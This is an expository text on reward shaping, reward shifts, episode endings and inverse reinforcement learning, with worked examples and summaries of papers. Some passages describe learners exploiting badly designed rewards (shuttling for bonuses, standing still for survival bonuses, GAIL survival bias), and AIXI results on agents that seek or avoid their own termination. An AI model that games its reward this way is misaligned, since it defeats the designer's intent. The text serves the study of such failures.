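Designers often want to add different amounts to the rewards for different steps, usually to encourage a learner towards a distant goal. Researchers call this *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

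The same thing can happen at the loading bay. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 9 for each move to the depot, and the trip back has a reward of 0. Moving to the depot once and staying there is worth 9 + 10.8 = 19.8. Shuttling back and forth forever earns the 9 on every second step, which is worth 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47, so the robot's best policy is to keep shuttling.

One remedy is to charge for the trip back. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a *potential*, to each state, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Starting from state s₀, the additions to the return are

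[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first of these terms shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, and so

new return = old return − Φ(s₀).

Suppose we assign each state a number, called its potential, and change each step's reward by adding the discounted potential of the next state and subtracting the potential of the current one. Every policy's value in a state then falls by that state's potential. The robot can't change the state it starts from, so this drop is the same for every policy. The differences between policies therefore stay the same, and so does the best policy.

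For the loading bay, let Φ be 0 at the bay and 10 at the depot. The move to the depot gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, as with the bonus. But each step spent at the depot gives 1.2 + 9 − 10 = 0.2, and the trip back gives −10. Moving and then staying is worth 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8, the same as before the shaping. Shuttling is worth 0 because each −10, discounted by 0.9, cancels the 9 before it.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. If Φ has the same value k in every state, shaping adds γk − k to the reward at each step, which equals c when k = −c/(1 − γ).

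Klassen points out that shaping also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, because the result holds for every policy. He adds that setting Φ to the value of each state under the best policy would make all the best values zero. The best action in each state then has an expected reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. Adding a large enough constant to every reward instead makes them all positive. The same policy can therefore be best whether expected rewards are never above zero or never below it.

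Designers don't know the best values in advance, so they use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal. A good estimate helps the learner without changing the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping rewards with such an estimate has the same effect on learning as a particular choice of starting Q-values.

### What the necessity theorem rules out

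According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the result that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy goes back to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) rediscovered it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and added a partial converse. People sometimes overstate this converse as "only potential-based shaping preserves the best policy".

Their theorem concerns an addition F to the reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. If F doesn't have the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), then for *some* transition probabilities and original rewards, no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it. According to the personal notes *Inverse RL*, once the transition probabilities and original rewards are fixed, more additions may leave the best policy unchanged.

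No potential produces a bonus of 0.5 for each step at the depot. Leaving the reward for staying at the bay unchanged requires Φ(bay) = 0, and adding 0.5 at the depot requires Φ(depot) = −5. The reward for moving from the bay to the depot would then have to change by −4.5, but the bonus leaves it unchanged. In the original problem, the bonus doesn't affect the best policy, because the robot should go to the depot anyway. But it does change the best policy in a similar problem where the depot originally gives only 1 per step. There, moving to the depot is worth 9 and staying at the bay is worth 10, but the bonus raises the value of moving to 13.5.

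A designer who knows nothing about the environment should use only shaping and scaling, but one who knows it well has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much more. In a given environment, the designer can choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state s. The new rewards can then be anything, provided that the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s under the old rewards, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action.

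One such change discards nearly everything in the original rewards. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, a reward of +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other is enough to make a given policy optimal. In the loading bay example, moving to the depot and staying there earn +1, and every other action earns −1. This keeps the best policy the same but changes the ranking of the others. Shuttling was worth 0 and staying at the bay was worth 10. Now shuttling is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, and staying at the bay is worth −10.

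Learners often fail to find the best policy. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward function should rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones that training might produce. Scaling, shifts and potential-based shaping all preserve this full ranking in continuing problems.

### Why rewards cannot express risk aversion

When an agent faces a single choice, a designer can make it more cautious by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to its utilities. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average. Taking square roots produces this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. Designers could do the same with returns if they found new rewards whose sum is always the square root of the old sum.

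A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the return into its logarithm, or into any of the other standard formulas for risk aversion (exponential, power and quadratic), unless all policies were equally good to begin with. This follows because, for these values of γ, if two Markov reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other.

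An example without discounting suggests why. Suppose a robot maximises the expected square root of its total and must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. If it has nothing so far, it should take the certain 5. If it already has 100, the certain 5 gives √105 ≈ 10.25, while the gamble gives an average of (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27, so it should gamble. The right choice depends on the total so far, but a Markov reward doesn't depend on that total.

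The condition on γ is needed. With γ = 0.2, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 rank all histories in the same order as 0, 1 and 3, even though the second set isn't an affine transformation of the first. In both cases, a higher reward now outweighs any later difference, because the smallest gap between rewards is 1 and all later rewards together are worth at most 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. But researchers rarely use discount factors that low.

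The theorem is about ranking histories, and it rules out caution about the total money received. To get that kind of caution, a designer can include the total so far in the state, which makes the problem much larger, or use a learning method built for risk. The theorem still allows caution about each step's money, since the designer can make the reward the square root of each payment. It also allows her to reward one particular cautious policy, and the +1 and −1 scheme works if that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

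Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for agents with several objectives. A single reward function can reproduce such an agent's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. A robot that minimises expected damage first, and considers expected time only to break ties, has no such weights except in degenerate cases, such as when both objectives rank the policies identically. The same is true of a robot that maximises the worse of two scores. If it has collected plenty of one score and little of the other, it should pursue the second, so its best action again depends on its past.

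### Which preferences add up

An agent whose preferences do not fit a sum of rewards may still fit the more general form in which each step has both a reward and a multiplier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this form from *memorylessness*, their name for the condition that the past does not affect how the agent compares futures. Put one step in front of every future, and the ranking of lotteries over those futures must stay the same. So the utility of "this step, then the future" and the utility of "the future" represent the same preferences. By the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they can differ only by a positive affine transformation:

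u(step, then future) = r + m × u(future).

The constant r is the step's reward, and the positive factor m is its multiplier.

Exponential risk aversion fits this form, even though no ordinary Markov reward can express it. Let the utility of a finite history be 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the undiscounted total and α measures how cautious the agent is. If the first step gives r and the rest G′, then

1 − e^(−α(r + G′)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) × (1 − e^(−αG′)).

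The multiplier e^(−αr) is below 1 after a gain and above 1 after a loss.

Additivity extends memorylessness to histories that make up only part of a lottery, and it makes every multiplier equal to 1. For example, one coin toss might give a step followed by a future on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives the step alone on heads and the future alone on tails. Additivity requires the agent to be indifferent between the two tosses, so r + m × u(future) must equal r + u(future), and m must be 1 unless the future is worth nothing. An agent that prefers the second toss because it dislikes having all its luck at once would violate the axiom.

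With additivity, the rewards are unique up to scaling. Adding a constant to each reward isn't allowed, because Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider finite histories of every length, including the empty one, and the constant would favour longer histories.

An agent may care only about where a history starts and ends. The utility of a history is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ, which is also the total that potential-based shaping adds over a whole history when γ = 1. Shaping thus adds a preference about where to end up, which has no effect in a continuing problem with discounting because the history never ends.

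Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had derived rewards with multipliers differently. He starts from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and assumes that these preferences do not depend on the time or on earlier events. He then adds three axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The first is that actions the agent would never get to take make no difference. The second is that the agent ranks plans the same way before and after an action. The third is that following one policy for longer and longer before switching to another gets ever closer to following the original policy forever.

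The last of these, *horizon continuity*, excludes some simple goals. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* describes an agent whose utility depends on whether it always chooses the same one of two actions. Suppose the utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it ever chooses the other. Switching then gives 0 however late it happens, while never switching gives 1. No discounted sum of bounded rewards can reproduce this difference, because rewards from late enough steps add almost nothing to the sum.

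The multiplier in Pitis's theorem may depend on the state and the action, and it may exceed 1 at some steps as long as the distant future is discounted overall. To illustrate the limits of a fixed γ, Pitis describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Walking forever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Pitis also assigns utilities to various combinations of walking and jumping. Given these utilities, the rewards that fit the best policy with γ = 0.9 make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same problem arises for every fixed γ below 1.

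Ordinary rewards still suffice if only the best policy matters. Pitis shows that for any γ below 1 one can set

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × (expected U\* of the next state),

where U\* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. The best policy and its values then come out right, but the ranking of the other policies may not, as with the cliff. So the claim that rewards can express any goal is much easier to defend when a goal means a single policy than when it means a ranking of all of them.

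### What behaviour leaves open about rewards

Researchers also work in the other direction. When a task is too complicated for anyone to write the rewards down, they watch an agent and try to infer its rewards. They can't detect a change to the rewards that leaves the observed behaviour the same, however much data they have.

Besides shaping and scaling, she has to deal with a change that Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*. Suppose a short cut gives 10 if a parcel arrives on time and 0 if it breaks, each with probability 0.5. Rewards of 5 in both cases have the same average, so all Q-values stay the same. Skalse and colleagues list what different kinds of evidence leave open:

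| What the observer sees | Changes to the rewards that she can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps exactly these actions optimal |
| Noisy choices of actions | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Choices between lotteries over histories | The same shaping, and scaling |

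The two kinds of evidence about histories also do not determine the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. The last row is the sequential version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, because a positive affine transformation of the return corresponds to scaling the rewards by a positive constant and shaping them with a potential that has the same value at every starting state.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than a perfect one. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × Q-value), so the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, and β sets how reliably it picks the best action. At the loading bay, moving at once is worth 10.8, and waiting one step before moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72. If β is 10, the robot moves at once 69% of the time. Doubling all the rewards would raise this to 83%, whereas a robot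 that never erred would move at once in either case. The observer can therefore measure the gap between the two values from how often the error-prone robot moves at once.

An observer can determine the scale of an agent's rewards only if they know β, which measures how reliable the agent is, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same choice probabilities. Even an observer who knows β can't determine the zero point, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change those probabilities.

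Comparisons between parts of histories can reveal the zero point. If people also compare fragments of different lengths, including a single step with no step at all, noisy comparisons determine the exact reward of every possible step. A reward of zero then means that a step is no better or worse than nothing happening. Even without noise, such comparisons reveal the sign of each reward, though not always its size. These results assume unlimited data and people who err exactly as the model describes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly.

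Rewards that an observer can't tell apart in one environment may lead to different best policies in another. Suppose the main road always gives 6 and the short cut succeeds half the time. The short cut is worth 5 on average if it gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and also if it gives 5 either way, so the robot takes the main road in both cases. In a city where the short cut succeeds 90% of the time, the first pair of rewards makes it worth 9, while the second still makes it worth 5. If the first pair is correct, an observer who had learned the second would wrongly keep the robot on the main road. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities differ, rewards that fit the old environment perfectly can imply any expected rewards in the new one. Watching the same agent in several environments narrows the range of rewards that could explain its behavior.

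### Comparing two reward functions

Someone who has inferred a reward function may want to know how close it is to the true one. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure, because doubling every reward can produce a large difference without changing how the function ranks policies. Researchers have therefore designed distance measures that first remove differences that don't affect the ranking.

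EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced, starts by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If someone has added a potential to R, the terms with Φ(s) and Φ(s′) cancel, as do the averages of Φ over the random states. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions, which is unaffected by scaling, and turns it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

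STARC, a later family of distances by Skalse and several co-authors, also uses the environment's transition probabilities. One version picks any fixed policy and replaces each reward with the action's Q-value minus the state's value. Shaping lowers both by Φ(s), so it cancels, and redistribution affects neither. Dividing by the size of the largest result removes the scale. For the loading bay, with "stay where you are" as the fixed policy, this gives:

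| Rewards | Stay at bay | Go to depot | Stay at depot | Go to bay | Q-value minus value for going to depot, to bay | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8, −3 | 0.27, −1 |
| Minus 5 | −4 | −5 | −3.8 | −5 | 0.8, −3 | 0.27, −1 |
| Shaped | 1 | 9 | 0.2 | −10 | 0.8, −3 | 0.27, −1 |
| Doubled | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.6, −6 | 0.27, −1 |

Staying always gives 0 because the fixed policy also stays. The distance between any two of the four reward functions is 0, even though they look quite different.

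EPIC and STARC handle redistribution differently. For the short cut that succeeds half the time, STARC treats rewards of 10 and 0 as equivalent to 5 and 5, which is correct as long as the robot stays in that city. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities and treats the two pairs as different, which is more useful if the robot might be sent somewhere else.

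## Why the zero point matters when an episode can end

A shift is harmless in a continuing problem because the agent collects the constant at every step, whatever it does. In an episodic problem, the agent collects the constant only until the episode ends, and its actions may determine when that happens. Scaling is still harmless, however long the episode lasts, but a shift can turn the best policy into the worst. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward in the episodic version of the pole-balancing task, each step gives −1 instead of +1, and the best policy is to drop the pole at once.

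### How the effect of a shift depends on length

A constant c that arrives at every step forever is worth c/(1 − γ). If the episode stops after T steps, the agent misses everything after that, which would have been worth γᵀc/(1 − γ). The shift therefore adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or simply cT if γ = 1. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 1 for a single step, 1.9 for two steps, 4.69 for six, and close to 10 for a very long episode. If the length depends on chance, the expected value of γᵀ takes the place of γᵀ. The shift is harmless when this number is the same for every policy, for instance because every episode lasts exactly 1000 steps.

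Suppose a robot can take a two-step route to a prize of 5 or a six-step route to a prize of 8. Every step gives 0 except the last, which gives the prize and ends the episode.

| Change to the rewards | Two steps, prize of 5 | Six steps, prize of 8 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.72 | Long |
| −1 on every step | 2.6 | 0.04 | Short |
| −1 on every step, but −10 on the last | −5.5 | −5.28 | Long |

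Subtracting 1 per step lowers the value of the short route by 1.9 and the long route by 4.69, which reverses the choice. Since the long route was only 0.22 ahead, subtracting just over 0.08 per step would have been enough. Adding 1 per step instead favors the long route, raising the short route's value to 6.4 and the long route's to 9.41. But if the robot can also wander forever without collecting either prize, doing so is worth 10, so the best policy is never to finish.

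Suppose the robot can also switch itself off, which ends the episode immediately with a return of 0. It should do so if the best return from carrying on is below 0, so negative rewards along the way don't by themselves make an early ending attractive. With a charge of 1 per step, the robot should still fetch the prize of 5, because its return is then 2.6. With a charge of 3 per step, the short route is worth 4.5 − 5.7 = −1.2 and the long route is worth even less, so it should switch off.

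### An ending as a reward of zero forever

The 0 for switching off works like any other reward. Ending an episode gives the same return as entering an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave and where it receives 0 at every step. With that state included, the robot's problem is a continuing one, and the designer who subtracted 1 from "every" reward left the infinitely many 0s in the absorbing state unchanged. Similarly, the analyst added 3 to every outcome in the prisoner's table but not to the outcome of fleeing the country, which was outside the table.

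To keep the order of the policies, the designer has to shift the zeros after the ending too. The agent takes no steps there, so the last real step has to carry the whole charge. If b is the amount to subtract, the last step gets

−b − γb − γ²b − … = −b/(1 − γ)

instead of −b. For b = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is −10. The short route's charges then come to −1 − 0.9 × 10 = −10. On the long route, the first five steps cost 4.1 and the last one 0.59 × 10 = 5.9, which is again 10. Both routes lose the same amount and the long one is back in front, as in the last row of the table.

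*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) derives this correction from potential-based shaping, as part of an algorithm that subtracts the average reward. It gives every ordinary state the potential b/(1 − γ) and the terminal state 0. This potential is undefined at γ = 1, because the zeros after the ending would need an infinite correction. Giving every ordinary state a potential of b instead avoids the problem. This subtracts (1 − γ)b on ordinary steps and b on the last one, so without discounting it subtracts only b, at the end of the episode. If every episode ends, subtracting a constant once per episode doesn't change which policy is best, but subtracting one on every step can.

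The terminal potential has to be 0 for any kind of shaping, not only for a constant shift. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the return of an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps:

new return = old return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term shrinks to zero in an endless history, but when an episode ends it remains, and it depends on where and when the agent stops. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states next to a starting state whose potential is 0. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first and 109 for entering the second, so the agent prefers the first even though its original reward is lower. This happens for any γ above 10/99. If both terminal potentials are set to 0, the shaped rewards are 0 and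 100, the same as the original rewards.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. That doesn't work, because the states just before the two endings may have different potentials, and the difference would affect which ending the agent chooses. The requirement also applies to any state in which an episode stops, including when it reaches a fixed step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions, and a terminal potential of 0 is the standard way to ensure this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to constant shifts, which can change the best policy where the agent moves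 into a terminal state.

### Idealised agents that avoid or seek death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied the same effect in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly general learner. AIXI, which no computer could run, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simple ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected return. Some of its hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions.

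They first prove that death in this sense has the same value as entering a state that gives 0 forever. This value follows from the missing terms in the return, so nobody has to program it in. Two further theorems concern a simpler agent that already knows its true environment. Both assume that rewards have upper and lower limits and that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't 0.

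- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs compare other actions with certain death, which has a value of 0. When rewards are between 0 and 1, some other action is worth more than 0, and when they are between −1 and 0, every other action is worth less. Shifting the rewards down by 1 therefore changes death from the worst thing that can happen to the agent to the best.

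These theorems don't cover uncertain death, and an agent whose rewards are all positive may still risk death for a larger reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives 1 and a risky action that gives 2 but has a 50% chance, each time, of ending the episode before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If the risk were 10%, taking it every time would be worth 1.64, so the agent should take it.

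The results also change when the agent has to learn about its environment. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course of action it follows, goes to 0 over time even if the true chance does not. Each step it survives is evidence that the environment is safe, and it can never observe its own death. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

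Martin and colleagues warn against assuming that real agents will behave like this one. They tentatively suggest that the effect could be useful, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, and so would not improve itself to a dangerous level. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous. The proposal also requires the value of the ending to stay at 0. If the designer models death as a state with its own reward, and shifts that reward with the others, the agent no longer prefers to die.

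Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability means death. (Hutter co-wrote both papers.) A hypothesis that stops making predictions might just leave open what comes next. The agent would then face a set of possible continuations with no probabilities for them, and it could decide by assuming the worst one. The table below applies both readings to their example with the 50% risk and to two shifted versions of it.

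| Rewards (safe, risky) | Missing probability as death: always safe, always risky | Missing probability as ignorance, worst case: always safe, always risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 0.67 | 1, 1.33 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0.33 | 0, 0.33 |
| −2, −1 | −2, −0.33 | −2, −1.67 |

In the first row, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent has nothing to lose by choosing the risky action. On the ignorance reading, that action is ahead by 0.33 in every row, because all histories are infinitely long and a shift adds the same amount to each. On the death reading, the risky action goes from 0.33 behind to 1.67 ahead. The two readings agree in the middle row, where the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever and is worth as much as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings agree whenever the lowest possible reward is 0.

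Neither reading is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they also admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Another option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the ending. The theorems on death are correct about any agent that counts an ending as 0, but the mathematics of AIXI doesn't settle whether a very capable agent would count it that way.

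### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Ordinary learning programs usually do count an ending as 0. This caused trouble in imitation learning, where a program infers rewards from demonstrations by an expert. In a popular method called GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), one network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than from the learner. The learner receives a higher reward the more its steps look like the expert's. Programmers have used several formulas for this reward:

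- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
- log D, which is never positive
- log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign

All three formulas increase with D, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice between them matters a great deal when episodes can end. The first acts as a bonus for staying alive and the second as a penalty for every step, whatever the expert was trying to do.

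They illustrate the problem with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight through them in that order. Suppose the learner returns from the middle to the start once before finishing. The step from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so D is 1/2 and the first formula gives a reward of 0.30 (with base-10 logarithms; another base would only scale the rewards). The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 0.48. The expert never goes back to the start, so the reward for that step is 0. With γ = 0.99, the learner earns 1.06 with the detour but only 0.77 by copying the expert exactly. It would earn about 15 by going back and forth forever.

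Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this *survival bias* and its opposite *termination bias*. They calculate when survival bias appears with a perfect discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the learner can finish and receive R, or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one and receive 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²). This total is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. It is 4.7R at γ = 0.9, and designers usually set γ higher.

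Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the third formula tends to give negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell an unskilled learner from an expert. The learner may then do better by ending the episode than by practising. Their remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. They add an input that marks whether the episode is over, so that the discriminator can learn whether being in the absorbing state is typical of the expert. If r is this learned reward, the last step is worth an extra γr/(1 − γ). This has the same form as the correction for a shift, except that the data determine r. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the sum directly was much less stable than learning it step by step, although *LS-IQ* (2023) later used the direct formula in a different imitation method.

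Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the learner reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure, when the learner opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order, or touches lava. The table gives the share of successful episodes. "Constant" means that D was fixed at 0.5, so the learner got the same reward for every step and no information from the expert.

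| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift (lava) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

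With positive rewards, the learner nearly always failed, and its episodes ran until the time limit. The most telling result is the constant negative reward, which solved Empty every time. A researcher who tested an imitation method only there could conclude that it had learned from the expert when it had learned nothing but to finish quickly. In GoToDoor, a learner that just opens the nearest of the four doors should succeed about a quarter of the time. (The table has 0.38, but Jena and colleagues' text gives 0.25.)

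The comparison between the better methods is weaker. Each figure comes from 60 episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so 0.93 and 0.97 differ by only two or three episodes. Jena and colleagues write that negative rewards fail when an episode can end in several ways, but success rates of 0.83 to 0.93 hardly amount to failure. The learned absorbing reward plausibly scored low because the method treats all endings as the same state and can't tell lava from the goal. However, Jena and colleagues tested their own variant, which learns only from fresh experience, while the original also reuses old experience. In all five worlds the aim is to finish, so the results don't show whether the formula with either sign would also work where the aim is to stay alive, which is where Kostrikov and colleagues expected it to fail.

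*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tasks that separates the two biases. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so subtracting 2 from every reward in the first task gives the second and reverses the best policy. Of three published implementations of GAIL, two matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random choice in the −1 task. The third did the reverse. A benchmark with only one of the two tasks would have ranked the implementations by their bias.

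Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. It sometimes did as well as the expert and sometimes no better than chance. The implementation only compared pieces of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks. The comparisons gave no information about whether the reward for a step should be positive or negative, so the learned reward kept the random sign it had before training. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that comparing pieces of different lengths would have provided that information.

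### Step penalties, survival bonuses and time limits

A designer who writes the rewards by hand makes the same choice explicitly. A penalty of 1 per step encourages a robot to finish quickly, and the size of the penalty determines how much reward the robot should give up to save a step. This works well if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. If the robot can also end it by driving off a ledge, the reward for reaching the goal has to outweigh the step penalties along the way, or the designer has to make the penalty for driving off the ledge large enough. In the example with the two routes, neither prize was worth fetching at a penalty of 3 per step, so driving off an unpenalized ledge next to the start would have been the best option.

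A bonus for staying alive suits tasks such as walking, where a fall ends the episode. If the bonus is too large compared with the reward for moving, the agent can do well by standing still. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, saw this in a simulated locomotion task without discounting, where an agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, raises the same concern about any bonus that repeats at every step. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, though it can still change which policy is best.

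*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) traces the problem to the value of 0 assigned after an episode ends. If all rewards are positive, 0 is lower than the value of any state the agent could have gone on to, and if all are negative, it is higher. The paper proposes giving endings a deliberately low value whatever the rewards are. This makes sense when an ending means a fall or a crash, but it would discourage a robot from finishing its task when finishing ends the episode. No default can be right for both kinds of task, because the designer has to decide how good it is for the episode to end.

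A time limit can stop an episode for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers often reset a simulation after, say, 1000 steps to give the agent varied experience. Many learning methods update the value of a state towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, but at an ending they use the reward alone. If the program treats a time limit as an ending, the update counts all later rewards as 0, although the agent could have carried on.

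Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step in a state it never has to leave, with γ = 0.9. The state is worth 10. If the program resets the robot every 10 steps and counts each reset as an ending, one update in ten uses a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.9v, where v is the current estimate of the state's value. The estimate settles at about 5.3, the solution of v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9v. The robot would then accept a reward of 7 to end the episode, even though continuing is worth 10. With −1 per step, the estimate is too high, about −5.3 for a state worth −10, so the robot may stay when it should leave.

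Pardo and colleagues argue that if the time limit is only a convenience for training, the program should still count the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, and leave it out only at real endings. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to make a simulated one-legged robot hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same change in two other simulated bodies, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often, and adds that researchers often leave this detail undocumented.

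If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which the agent can wait for 0 or jump for 1, but after jumping it receives −1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait and then jump on the last step, which an agent can't learn if it doesn't know the time left. They also tested agents in a small grid with prizes of 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and only three steps per episode. An agent that knew the time left stayed where it was if both prizes were out of reach, while the standard agent moved anyway and took the penalties. An agent that ignored the limit in its updates headed for the most rewarding prize, which is the best policy if the episode doesn't actually stop after three steps. A one-legged robot that knew the time left learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which gained it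 some distance. It then fell, but too late for the fall to reduce its reward.

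## How adding a constant changes exploration and value learning

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged when episodes never end or all have the same length. It can still determine whether a learning program finds that policy after hundreds of steps or millions, because the program compares each new reward with its current estimates, which start at values set before it receives any reward.

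### How a step penalty organises a search

*Q-learning*, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, the program updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, ·), is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards this target.

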